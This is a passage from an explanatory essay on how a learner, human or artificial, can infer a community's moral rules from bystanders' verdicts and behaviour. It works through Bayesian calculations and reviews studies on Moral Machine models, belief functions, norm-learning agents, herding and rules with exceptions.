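| Anyone, at random | 5% | Very little change |
| Anyone, at random | 15% | Complete shift to impartial principles after many generations |
| Anyone, at random | 25% | Impartial principles dominant after three generations |
| Mostly people they already dealt with | 5% | Almost no change |
| Mostly people they already dealt with | 25% | Impartial principles overtook the others after about ten generations |

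With internal alignment switched off, attachments caused little or no change, no matter how many agents formed them. A moral exemplar could shift the weights within one generation, but the shift kept growing only if later generations also learned from the exemplar, as they might from stories about a saint.

When the society began with impartial weights, new attachments within the in-group did not make it parochial again, because people who already value everyone find no inconsistency in loving a neighbour. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a moral ratchet. But the ratchet simulation included only positive attachments. In a separate simulation, hatred for one person (a φ of −1) narrowed a single learner's impartial weights, so the ratchet gives little reason to expect real societies to keep their progress.

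These simulations show what would happen if people revised their weights in this way, not that people do. They also don't establish whether anyone is justified in adopting the values of those she happens to love.

### Moral Machine judgements

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies the hierarchical model to real judgements from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. By October 2017 the website had collected over 30 million responses from more than 3 million people. Each session has 13 dilemmas, in which the car will kill one set of characters or another. The characters come in 20 types, including a female doctor, an old man and a dog. The dilemmas also vary in who is a passenger and who is crossing against a red light.

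Kim and colleagues replaced the six relationships with 18 abstract features, such as being young, old, female, a doctor or non-human. They used a fixed table of ones and zeros to specify which features each character had. The value of an outcome was the sum of the weights of the features saved, and the logistic function converted the difference in value between two outcomes into a probability. Saving a female doctor instead of a man could therefore reflect a weight on doctors, a weight on women, or both.

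Kim and colleagues' group model also allowed weights to be correlated. If people in a country who give infants a high weight also tend to give pregnant women a high weight, a learner who has seen someone save an infant can guess how that person would treat a pregnant woman. As an illustration, they inferred both individual and group weights for 99 respondents from Denmark.

For the main test, they took 10,000 respondents and drew samples of between 4 and 128 people. They fitted the model to each person's first eight judgements and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

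| Model | What it weighs | Whose weights it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Types of character | One set for everybody |
| Benchmark 2 | Abstract features | One set for everybody |
| Benchmark 3 | Abstract features | A separate set for each person, with no group |
| Hierarchical model | Abstract features | A separate set for each person, linked through the group |

The hierarchical model became steadily more accurate as the sample grew, although it still had only eight judgements from each person. Benchmark 3 did not improve, because without a group it could learn nothing about one person from another. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over benchmark 3 to pooling people, and its advantage over benchmark 2 to allowing for individual differences. Pooling helps because eight choices between two options are far too few to determine 18 weights.

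They also examined how long people took to answer, using 22,451 judgements by 1,727 respondents in the United States. People were slower on the dilemmas where the model put the probability of swerving near one half. One would expect this if they were comparing two sums of similar size, though people could be slow over close cases for other reasons.

### Choosing the features in advance

A model that sums weights can only give weights to features it already includes. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, measured how much accuracy this limit loses by comparing such a model with a neural network, which can form its own combinations of features. On about 12 million Moral Machine decisions, a model with a weight for each character, a penalty for swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally was right 76.3 per cent of the time, compared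 with 77.4 per cent for the network.

Although the gap was small, the model made some large errors. In one dilemma, a car could either hit a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally or swerve into a cat that was crossing legally. 78 per cent of people saved the woman, but the model predicted 41 per cent, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Agrawal and colleagues noticed the pattern when they inspected the errors, and added a feature for dilemmas that set humans against animals. This and five similar features raised accuracy to 77.1 per cent.

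The new feature then needed an exception of its own, because people were less inclined to prefer a human to an animal when the human was a criminal. A fuller study, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), confirmed this experimentally and found another effect that a sum of weights misses. If people simply summed weights, adding the same woman to both sides of a dilemma would change nothing, because her weight would cancel out. That was roughly true unless the children were crossing illegally. People chose to save a girl crossing illegally over an old woman more often than they chose to save a girl and a woman, both crossing illegally, over an old woman and a woman. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for breaking the law but not the adult with her.

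Matching the network's accuracy took four rounds of adding features. Trying every combination instead would be hard even in this artificial setting, which has more than 11,000 combinations of just three features.

Leaving a feature out of a model can also mislead the learner about the features that are in it. Stanley and colleagues warn that using a model with no term for altruism will lead us to attribute generosity to a dislike of inequality. Suppose the judge counted kin equally, and approved of giving the seed to the brother only because the man had promised it to him. If the newcomer's model leaves out promises, she will put the probability that the judge gives kin double weight at 0.86. She will also put the probability that he would approve of the same gift without a promise at 0.65, when it is actually 0.12.

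As future work, Kim and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that infers the features and lets their number grow with the data. On the Moral Machine, such a method would at least have a complete description of each dilemma. The newcomer in the village may not have one, because a bystander may respond to something the newcomer never thought to record. Some considerations also count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, and a single fixed weight can't represent that.

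Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give an example in which a weight has to change with a person's role. A parent may usually favour her own child, but when she chaperones a school trip she has to look after all the children equally. A learner could add "is acting as a chaperone" to her features, but she would then need similar features for judges, referees, teachers and nurses, and would be listing exceptions again.

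## Combining the verdicts of many judges

So far the newcomer has listened to one or two bystanders at a time. If ten people condemn the same broken promise, she has to decide how much evidence the other nine verdicts add to the first.

If the ten are disinterested and judge independently, each condemnation multiplies her odds by 4.5, as before, so together they multiply them by 4.5^10, or about 3.4 million. But if nine of the ten are only repeating the first man's opinion, the ten condemnations together multiply her odds by just 4.5, taking her from even odds to 4.5 to 1.

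Most villages fall somewhere in between. Suppose the first man condemns the act, and each of the other nine repeats him with probability c and otherwise judges for himself. Then:

P(another condemns | first condemned, R) = c + (1 − c) × 0.9

P(another condemns | first condemned, not R) = c + (1 − c) × 0.2

| Chance that each later speaker copies | Ratio for each later condemnation | Odds after ten condemnations |
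|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 3.4 million to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 281 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 8.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 to 1 |

A later speaker who lets the act pass after others have condemned it cannot have been copying them, so the probability of his verdict is (1 − c) × 0.1 with the rule and (1 − c) × 0.8 without it. The factor (1 − c) cancels, so his verdict divides the odds in favour of the rule by eight, however often people copy. If they copy nine times in ten, it takes more than 28 further condemnations to offset one dissenting verdict.

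Judges who never speak to each other may still not be independent if something affects all their verdicts. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the man who broke his promise is so disliked that everybody would condemn him whatever he did. Four condemnations then favour the rule by 13 to 1, but ten favour it by only 7.6 to 1, and a hundred out of a hundred are hardly evidence for it. This is because a bystander condemns a breach only nine times in ten even if the group holds the rule, so about ten of the hundred should have let it pass. Complete agreement therefore suggests that they dislike the man. The newcomer would learn more from one verdict on somebody else's broken promise than from ninety more verdicts on this man's.

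### Two opinions about shoes

Speakers may also say things they don't believe. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) offers a mathematical theory of how an artificial agent could learn what a population believes from what its members say, allowing for ambiguous and unreliable speakers. He developed it with his adviser, Kenneth Forbus. The theory assumes that speakers state rules outright, so the learner only has to combine their statements and doesn't have to infer a rule's scope from particular cases.

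The theory starts from five axioms about how to combine them. Bayesian updating satisfies all five under fairly mild conditions.

| Axiom | What it requires | When Bayesian updating satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive pooling | Speakers who agree strengthen each other's claims, and speakers who disagree weaken them | Whenever their statements are independent evidence |
| Commutativity | The order of the statements makes no difference | Whenever the rule stays the same |
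| Associativity | It makes no difference how the learner groups the statements, so she can update as she goes | Always |
| Idempotence | Going over the same statement again adds nothing | If the learner remembers having counted it |
| Non-dictatorship | No speaker completely overrides another | Unless the learner gives some statement a probability of zero |

In the theory's main example, a visitor to a remote island wants to know whether its people, the Flarps, think one must wear shoes in public. Her friend Mary, who has moved there, whispers to her in the library that she doesn't have to. Later a barista called Demarcus, whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put on his shoes.

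The visitor estimates how reliable each speaker is by asking how often she would say what she believed in the same position. She thinks she would be sincere 90 per cent of the time when whispering to a friend, and 30 per cent of the time with an angry boss nearby. She therefore sets Mary's reliability at 0.9 and Demarcus's at 0.3.

This method has the same weakness as the newcomer's use of her own temper to predict other people's complaints. If the visitor always stands up to her boss, she will trust Demarcus far too much. The problem is worse for an artificial agent, which may never have been tempted to say something it doesn't believe. The theory's proponents acknowledge this as an unsolved "cold start problem".

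### Belief and plausibility

A norm about shoes can make them obligatory, optional or forbidden. If Mary is sincere, her statement rules out "obligatory" and supports the set {optional, forbidden}, to which the theory assigns 0.9. If she is not, it supports nothing in particular, so the theory assigns the remaining 0.1 to the set of all three possibilities. For Demarcus's statement, the theory likewise assigns 0.3 to "obligatory" and 0.7 to the full set.

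A rule devised by the statistician Arthur Dempster multiplies these numbers for each combination.

| | Demarcus sincere (0.3) | Demarcus not sincere (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mary sincere (0.9) | 0.27: contradiction | 0.63: optional or forbidden |
| Mary not sincere (0.1) | 0.03: obligatory | 0.07: could be any of the three |

The theory assumes that a belief of any one Flarp is a belief of the Flarps, so Mary and Demarcus can't both be sincere. The visitor discards the 0.27 assigned to that case and divides the other numbers by the remaining 0.73. This gives 0.863 to "optional or forbidden", 0.041 to "obligatory" and 0.096 to the full set.

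A belief function adds up the support that a set of possibilities has from evidence pointing to that set or to part of it. Plausibility also counts evidence that is merely compatible with the set. With m for the amount assigned to a set:

belief(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that lies inside A

plausibility(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps A

The belief that shoes are not obligatory is 0.863, and its plausibility is 0.863 + 0.096 = 0.959. The theory treats a norm as established when the average of the two is at least 0.9, an admittedly arbitrary threshold. Here the average is 0.911, so the visitor can take her shoes off without expecting complaints, unless shoes are forbidden. Nothing she has heard supports "optional" over "forbidden". Each on its own has a belief of zero and a plausibility of 0.959.

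To satisfy the last axiom, the learner in this theory keeps a little doubt about every speaker, 0.1 by default. Otherwise, if the visitor considered Mary completely reliable, Demarcus's verdict would not affect the result.

### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian visitor needs a prior over the norms and a likelihood for each statement. Suppose she gives each of the three norms a probability of 1/3. She assumes that a sincere speaker is certain to make the statement if it is true, and that an insincere speaker would make it whatever the norm is.

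| Norm | Prior | Probability of Mary's statement | Probability of Demarcus's statement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | 1/3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.033 |
| Optional | 1/3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.233 |
| Forbidden | 1/3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.233 |

The probability that shoes are not obligatory is therefore (0.233 + 0.233) ÷ 0.5 = 0.933. If an insincere speaker would make the statement only half the time, the probability rises to 0.953.

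The argument for belief functions is that such priors are unavailable, because nobody can count how often a population holds each belief the way they can count how often dice land on each number. On this view, the visitor does have a basis for judging sincerity, because she knows how often she speaks sincerely herself. Belief functions, which the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in 1976, let her use probabilities about whether Mary is sincere to support a conclusion about what the Flarps believe.

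This objection to priors is too strong. A visitor who has learned the customs of ten other places can estimate how often people require shoes, just as the newcomer estimated the share of a group's rules that were act-based. The reliability figures are also guesses. If the visitor may assume that a stranger is as sincere as she is, she may presumably also use her own society's norms, with suitable caution, to form a prior about the stranger's norms.

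Leaving out the prior can also mislead the visitor. Suppose she knows that nine out of ten societies in that region require shoes. Her probability that shoes are not obligatory should then be only 0.44, well below the belief of 0.863 she reaches without the prior. Belief functions also give 0.44 if she combines her prior with the two statements using Dempster's rule. The plausibilities of "not obligatory" and "obligatory", 0.959 and 0.137, are in the ratio 7 to 1, the same ratio as the Bayesian likelihoods. The statements therefore carry the same weight in both methods, which differ only in whether she must start from a prior.

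Belief functions do have an advantage when she knows nothing. Before anybody had spoken, her prior of 1/3 for each norm implied that shoes were probably not obligatory. If she had listed only two possibilities, "obligatory" and "not obligatory", and treated them as equally probable, her answer would have been 0.875 instead of 0.933. Belief functions avoid this dependence on how she divides the possibilities, and also show how much of her uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence.

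Neither method protects the learner from people who copy each other. Dempster's rule assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and idempotence only stops her from counting the same statement twice. If ten people in Demarcus's position repeat a single opinion, the rule treats this as ten independent pieces of evidence and raises the belief from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7^10 = 0.97. The theory's proponents are considering counting only each speaker's latest statement, which would limit the influence of one person who makes many statements, but not of ten people who copy each other.

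Assuming that a member's belief is the group's belief causes a different problem. If Mary and Demarcus were both 90 per cent reliable, "obligatory" and "not obligatory" would each receive a belief of 0.47, as though one of them must be insincere. They might both be sincere and disagree, which a hierarchical model can represent.

### Learning a norm from people who keep it

People also reveal their rules by following them. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built artificial agents that learn norms by watching what others do, without any praise or condemnation. The agents live in a simulated world with apple trees and a river. They gain reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Possible norms include a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory, and a duty for agents in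 the role of cleaner to clean the river once it is more than 30 per cent dirty.

A learner assumes that everyone else knows a shared set of norms and follows it while pursuing their own interests. It then infers the norms from their actions by inverse planning. Suppose an agent next to ripe apples on foreign land would take them with probability 0.8 without a norm against it and 0.1 with one. If the agent walks past, the likelihood ratio in favour of the norm is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, the same as for a bystander's condemnation.

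In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents follow five of the 68 norms it considered possible. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier systems that learned by trial and error had needed millions. The exception was a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand them over and often failed, and the learner took this as evidence against the duty. After 300 steps, it gave the duty a probability of only about 0.4.

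The learner also adopted many norms that nobody was following. By the end, it gave a probability of at least 0.95 to an average of 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted at that level were real. For example, it concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. No agent had ever moved in those conditions, but only because the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute some of the other errors to a shortcut in the calculation, which updates the probability of each norm as if it were the only one. An action that one norm fully explains can then also count as evidence for an overlapping norm.

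They next gave agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a novice. Six agents, three of them initially experienced, lived through three generational cycles.

| | Prohibition on eating too many apples | Cleaner's duty to clean the river |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a novice could learn it from | All five other agents | The one other agent with the same role |
| Result | Passed on even with lifespans of 50 steps | Not reliably passed on even with lifespans of 600 steps |

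Experienced agents gave up their duties too. Every ten steps, each agent chose which norms to follow based on its current beliefs, and if it dropped a duty halfway through a task, it abandoned the task. Observers then saw fewer examples of the duty and became less sure of it, which made them less likely to perform it themselves.

In the last experiment, three agents started with no norms. Each tried out norms it thought might exist, the others took this as evidence that the norms did exist, and over 300 steps the group came to agree on several of them. Many served no purpose. Here too the agents made the copying error, treating one another as independent witnesses to an established norm when they were all guessing and watching each other. A newcomer to a village can be wrong about its existing rules, but if enough villagers are newcomers who make the same mistake, the rule they imagine may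 become real, because a norm that everybody believes in and follows is in force.

The agents had a built-in motive to obey any norm they believed in, so the simulation explains how a group might keep track of its norms, but not why anyone would follow them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that punishment and approval would serve as both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply.

### Condemnation as a signal to everyone who hears it

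The newcomer has treated condemnation as evidence of a rule that already exists in people's minds. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) connects the two more closely by defining a norm as behaviour that a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages, where the convention extends across a large group of people who are mostly strangers. An earlier version of the theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), defines a sanction in its glossary as any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. A sanction can be as slight as a frown or a piece of gossip.

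Many accounts treat a sanction as a reward or punishment that changes the target's incentives. Leibo and colleagues emphasise its effect on everyone else who hears of it. If somebody tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister suffers nothing, but the friend may change their idea of how prime ministers should behave, and then complain and vote differently.

One account models a person's mind on a large language model, a program that learns from text to predict how a sequence continues. In this account, people act by completing the pattern of what someone like them does in a situation like this one. A sanction adds information to the situation that makes the condemned act less likely. It needs no fixed value as a punishment, because people learn from their society which responses express disapproval. People follow conventions because of precedent, and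 a behaviour becomes more likely as it makes up a greater share of the cases they remember.

If nine villagers merely repeat the first man's complaint about a broken promise, the newcomer has only one piece of evidence about whether a rule existed before he spoke. But ten villagers now condemn broken promises, and if they keep doing so, that pattern of condemnation is the norm. The newcomer should therefore discount the repetition when inferring what people privately believe, but she should still use it to predict what they will complain about next, since an eleventh villager who copies the others will probably join in.

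The argument for the theory is that it explains familiar facts about norms without assuming fixed preferences. There is little direct evidence for it so far. For example, Leibo and colleagues only conjecture that newcomers adopt existing norms by observing sanctions. A Bayesian learner would do the same, so confirming the conjecture would not show which account was right.

### Agreement between groups

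Agreement between villages bears on the separate question of whether a moral claim is relative to a group, which came up in the case of marriage between cousins. Ayars and Nichols have argued that consensus is evidence that the claim is not relative.

Suppose the newcomer asks in ten villages whether breaking a promise is wrong. If the answer is relative, she assumes that each village is equally likely to say yes or no, independently of the others. If there is one answer for everyone, she assumes that it is equally likely to be yes or no and that each village gets it right with probability 0.9.

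| Villages that say breaking a promise is wrong | Which hypothesis the answers favour |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | One answer for everyone, by 179 to 1 |
| 8 of 10 | One answer for everyone, by 2.2 to 1 |
| 7 of 10 | A relative answer, by 4 to 1 |
| 5 of 10 | A relative answer, by 165 to 1 |

The villages must be independent here too. If all ten were founded by families from the same town, they would probably agree even about a purely local custom. The newcomer has also assumed that villages are good at finding the right answer if there is one, but a whole community can be wrong.

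### How people respond to a divided crowd

In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how people change their moral verdicts when they learn how others judged. They took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Forum readers had given 54,827 verdicts on them. Each of the 2,159 participants judged two of the dilemmas twice. Between the first and second verdicts, one group saw how the readers had divided, another saw what share of each side had sounded certain, a third saw both, and a control group did an unrelated task.

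The researchers counted a judgement as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if the verdict stayed the same and confidence rose. They measured strengthening only among participants who had not started at full confidence.

| Information shown | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How readers divided | 15.9% | 25.9% |
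| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Participants who saw only how readers had divided weakened their judgement 27.3 per cent of the time if they were in the minority, and 7.9 per cent if they were in the majority. A Bayesian would expect a difference in this direction, but the effect is much smaller than it would be if participants had treated the readers as independent and informative judges. Suppose that 30 of 50 readers disagree with a participant, and that each reader's verdict favours its own side by only 1.5 to 1. Together, the ten extra verdicts favour the majority's side by 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. Yet nearly three quarters of the time, participants in the minority did not become less confident.

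They may have had good reason. Forum readers can see each other's comments, so their verdicts are not independent, and some participants objected that Reddit users were unrepresentative. A participant may also have thought the majority held a different standard from hers, in which case its verdicts were evidence about the majority's rules and gave her no reason to change her own. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations from stubbornness.

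The effect of certainty is harder to defend. When participants saw only how certain each side was, they tended to move further towards a side when it was more confident. When they also saw how many readers had taken each side, their views still tended to weaken less when their own side was more confident, but the other side's confidence was no longer clearly associated with a change in their views. If confidence is a sign of reliability, a learner should give it the same weight on both sides. Chen and colleagues point out that this asymmetry could help a minority resist pressure when it is right, but could also keep mistakes from being corrected. These findings about certainty are correlations, because the researchers randomised which kind of information people saw but not how certain the readers of each dilemma were.

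### Recent verdicts and old ones

If a group's rule stays the same, a Bayesian learner gives old verdicts as much weight as new ones. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (Kusev, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that people instead follow whatever rule has recently worked for them.

Participants in the experiments chose which of two groups of hostages to save. Each group appeared as a picture of a die with silhouettes of people inside its spots. Both dice always showed the same number of people, but one had more spots and the other had more people in each spot. Some participants learned from feedback that the die with fewer spots was "correct", and others learned that the die with more spots was. A control group received no feedback. After 30 trials, everyone made 20 more choices without feedback.

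In the first experiment, 130 participants learned these arbitrary rules well and kept using them after the feedback stopped. In the second, with 240 participants, one die in the later trials showed more people than the other.

| Earlier feedback | Choices that saved more people when that die had fewer spots | Choices that saved more people when that die had more spots |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer spots "correct" | 96% | 67% |
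| More spots "correct" | 66% | 97% |
| None | 89% | 85% |

Kusev and colleagues conclude that people follow a recency strategy, using the latest rule they have learned, until one option would save more lives. But the experiments did not test whether recent feedback counts for more than old feedback. Each participant's feedback followed a single rule throughout, so someone who weighed all 30 trials equally would have learned the same rule as someone who remembered only the last few.

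A better test would change the rule partway through. Suppose the feedback favours fewer spots for twenty trials and then more spots for ten, and a learner thinks that one piece of feedback in ten is a mistake. If she is sure that the rule never changes, each piece of feedback shifts her odds by a factor of 9, and the surplus of ten leaves her odds at 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, to 1 in favour of fewer spots. Someone who relies on recent feedback would choose more spots, and so would a Bayesian who allowed for change. Even if the Bayesian initially thought a switch after the twentieth trial was a thousand times less probable than a constant rule of fewer spots, the last ten trials would make the switch 3.5 million times more probable. Following recent verdicts is a sensible way to learn from a group whose rules may be changing.

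The second experiment also does not show that people abandoned what they had learned. All 30 trials fit "choose the die with fewer spots" and "save more people, and if the numbers are equal, choose the die with fewer spots" equally well, because the numbers of people were always equal during training. The likelihood ratio between the two rules is therefore 1, and only a participant's prior could favour one over the other. Most people probably already believed that it is better to save more lives. They could have learned the rule about spots perfectly while assuming from the start that it did not apply when one option saved more people.

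## How a model can learn a rule that has exceptions

An exception is a case that a rule's wording covers but in which the rule gives the wrong answer. A rule about spots has an exception if it is overridden when one choice saves more people. Most moral rules have exceptions. People teach children to keep promises, but they excuse a man who breaks one to pull a child out of a river. A learner who reads rules literally can't make sense of this.

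Suppose the newcomer assumes that bystanders' judgements are never mistaken. She has heard bystanders condemn forty broken promises, and she is nearly sure that the group holds the strict rule "breaking a promise is wrong, whatever the reason". Then a man misses a meeting because he stopped to rescue a child, and a well-informed bystander says sincerely, "That was all right." Under the strict rule, this verdict has a probability of zero. The rule's probability therefore falls to zero, however many condemnations she has already heard, and no later condemnation can raise it.

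A model can avoid this by treating the approval as an error, by writing the exception into the rule, or by letting a more important rule override this one.

### Treating the approval as an error

The simplest fix is to assume a noise rate, the share of verdicts that depart from the judge's own rule by error or accident. With a noise rate of 5 per cent, the strict rule gives the approval a probability of 0.05 instead of 0. If the group had no rule about promises, a bystander would let a breach pass with probability 0.8, as before, so the approval favours "no rule" by 16 to 1. But each condemnation favours the strict rule by 0.95 to 0.2, or 4.75 to 1, so two more condemnations outweigh the approval.

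A noise rate can account for mistakes that could affect any verdict, such as a slip of the tongue or a misheard story, but it can't represent a pattern. Suppose the newcomer hears 100 verdicts, in which bystanders condemn all 90 ordinary breaches and excuse all ten that saved a life. If the strict rule is her only candidate and she estimates the noise rate from these verdicts, she will set it at 10 per cent. She will then expect bystanders to condemn nine in ten breaches of either kind, although so far they have condemned every ordinary breach and no life-saving one.

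### Writing the exception into the rule

To represent the pattern, she needs a second candidate rule, "breaking a promise is wrong, unless it is done to save a life". With the same noise rate, the approval has a probability of 0.95 under this rule and 0.05 under the strict rule, so the likelihood ratio is 19 to 1 in favour of the rule with the exception.

However, she has no reason to give the two rules equal priors. She could have added countless other clauses to the strict rule, and most would be wrong. Suppose she initially thinks the rule with this clause is 1/50 as probable as the strict one.

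| Approved life-saving breaches | Evidence in favour of the clause | Overall odds in favour of the clause | Probability of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 19 to 1 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 361 to 1 | 7.2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 6,859 to 1 | 137 | 0.99 |

After one approval, she should still think the bystander probably made a mistake. After a second approval, from another bystander about another rescue, she should think that the group makes an exception and that the first bystander was probably not mistaken.

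The forty condemnations all concerned ordinary breaches, which both rules condemn, so they don't affect these odds. The odds depend heavily, though, on which breaches bystanders approve of. Suppose that five of 100 breaches saved a life, and that bystanders approve of five of the 100. If they approve of the five life-saving breaches, the evidence favours the clause by 19^5, or about 2.5 million to 1. If they approve of five ordinary breaches and condemn the life-saving ones, the evidence is just as strong against it.

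The result also depends on the noise rate. At 1 per cent, an approval favours the clause by 99 to 1, so one approval is enough to put the clause ahead. At 20 per cent, the ratio is 4 to 1 and it takes three approvals. At 40 per cent, it takes ten. A learner that assumes people often make mistakes will therefore be slow to find real exceptions, and if it assumes they never do, it will add an exception for every mistake they make.

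The newcomer must also decide how wide the exception is. The first approval fits "unless it is done to save a life", "unless it is done to save a child" and "unless it is done to help somebody in danger". It favours each of these over the strict rule by 19 to 1 but does not distinguish between them, and neither would approval of a second case in which a child is saved. If a bystander excuses a man who broke a promise to save his elderly neighbour from a fire, that judgement favours the clause about lives over the clause about children by 19 to 1.

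### Why a longer rule starts out less probable

The figure of 50 was an assumption, but a general method can supply such figures. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) describes a model in which a grammar generates every candidate rule through a series of random choices. At each step, one choice determines whether the rule gets another condition. If it does, further choices determine which feature the condition concerns and whether that feature must be present or absent. The grammar can also add a whole alternative set of conditions, joined to the first by "or". A rule's prior is the product of the probabilities of the choices that produce it, so longer rules generally have lower priors.

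Goodman and colleagues don't fix the probabilities of the choices in advance. They treat every possible setting of these probabilities as equally likely and average over all of them. With twelve features available, their formula makes a rule with two conditions 52 times less probable than a rule with one. Continuing instead of stopping accounts for a factor of 2, picking the particular feature for a factor of 13, and requiring its absence instead of its presence for another factor of 2. Adding the condition "he was not saving a life" to "the man broke a promise" therefore makes the rule about 50 times less probable, which is reasonable for a learner who has a dozen features to consider.

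A second clause lowers the rule's prior probability by a further factor of about 47, and each later clause lowers it by nearly the same factor. At a noise rate of 5 per cent, each clause therefore needs about two approvals of its own. Learning a rule with five exceptions would take about ten well-placed verdicts, which is manageable as long as the learner has the right features.

The model also has a noise rate. Each example has a probability of e^(−b) of being an outlier, one that the learner should ignore. If Q is the number of examples a rule gets wrong:

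P(rule | examples) is proportional to P(rule) × e^(−bQ)

Goodman and colleagues illustrate this with nine objects, each with four features, of which five belong to a category and four do not. A one-feature definition gets seven of the nine right. A definition with two alternatives, each requiring two features, gets all nine right, but its prior is tens of thousands of times lower. When the model treats outliers as common (b = 1, an outlier probability of 0.37), two one-feature definitions are the most probable, with posteriors of 0.234 each. When it treats them as rare (b = 6, an outlier probability of 0.0025), the long definition is the most probable at 0.059, and the best one-feature definitions have 0.027. Even then, no definition has a high posterior, and the model classifies a new object by adding up the probabilities of all the definitions that include it.

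There is good evidence that people learn categories in roughly this way. With only b to adjust, the model closely matched people's average judgements in a well-known experiment with these nine objects (R² = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit). RULEX, an older model of rules and exceptions, did equally well, but its full version has nine adjustable quantities. In another experiment, two features each predicted the category imperfectly, and a more complicated combination of two others predicted it perfectly. People relied on the single features early in training and on the combination by the end. The model shifts in the same way when b increases, though it fits the late judgements (R² = 0.95) better than the early ones (R² = 0.69).

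Goodman and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 47 students learned to recognise species of imaginary amoebas with seven features. After seeing three to six members of a species and two non-members for at most half a minute, the students classified all 128 possible amoebas. Most appeared to follow a rule that used only one or two features. People who have seen few examples apparently settle for a simple rule, much as the newcomer should after one approval.

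Goodman and colleagues explain individual answers by suggesting that each person holds only one rule, or a few, drawn at random in proportion to the rules' posterior probabilities. If each person held one rule, 28 per cent of newcomers who had heard a single approval would believe in the exception and 72 per cent would hold the strict rule. Two people could then disagree about a group's exceptions after hearing the same verdicts.

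But promises differ from amoebas because most people already expect a rule to give way when a life is at stake, while nobody has an opinion about amoeba species in advance. That expectation could be an overhypothesis, learned from other rules. Suppose the newcomer already knows ten of the group's rules, and three of them have a clause about saving lives. By the formula she used for act-based rules, the probability that the next rule has one is (3 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or one third. The odds that the rule has the clause then start at 0.5 instead of 0.02, and a single approval raises them to 9.5.

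### Ten people once, or one person ten times

In the model of Goodman and colleagues, repeating the same examples has the same effect as increasing b. An example with a 0.05 chance of being an outlier when shown once has a 0.0025 chance when shown twice. This is sensible if errors are independent slips, but less sensible for verdicts, because a villager with unusual views will repeat them each time the newcomer asks.

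In *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, Endress and Ahmed (2022) studied how people generalise about a group when some members may be exceptions. They drew on an idea from language learning. English past tenses usually end in "-ed", and linguists have suggested that children learn this because the ending appears on many different verbs. "Went" is very common, but it is only one verb, so it doesn't lead children to change the rule.

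The 144 participants read about a traveller called Noah who spent ten days in each of several imaginary cities. In one version of a story, Noah saw the same woman wearing sunglasses at a bus stop every day, and in the other he saw a different woman each day. The 24 behaviours were good, bad or neutral. Participants answered on a four-point scale, and the table shows how often they chose one of the two higher points.

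| Question | Ten people, once each | One person, ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Are others in the city likely to do this? | 71% | 45% |
| Would others in the city find it morally acceptable? | 72% | 62% |
| Do you find it morally acceptable? | 64% | 61% |

Variety had a large effect on what participants thought people did, a smaller one on what they thought the city accepted, and very little on their own moral judgements. In separate analyses, the effect on their own judgements was significant for neutral behaviours but not for good and bad ones, about which participants probably already had firmer opinions. But the two effects did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that variety affects people's own judgements only when the behaviour is neutral.

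Endress and Ahmed explain the importance of variety with a Bayesian model. An observer asks whether the people she has seen are typical of the group or exceptions to it, and assumes that each person behaves consistently. Having seen a woman wear sunglasses once, the observer expects to see her wear them again, so the next nine sightings tell her nothing new. Let α be the probability of the behaviour if it is typical of the group, β its lower background probability, ε the share of exceptions, and T the number of different people who do it. The likelihood ratio in favour of "typical" is:

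1 ÷ [(1 − ε) × β/α + ε]^T

If the behaviour is four times as probable when it is typical, and one person in ten is an exception, seeing a new person do it multiplies the odds that it is typical by 3.1. Seeing ten people do it multiplies the odds by about 76,000, but seeing one person do it ten times multiplies them by only 3.1. If half of the people might be exceptions, seeing ten people do it multiplies the odds by only 110.

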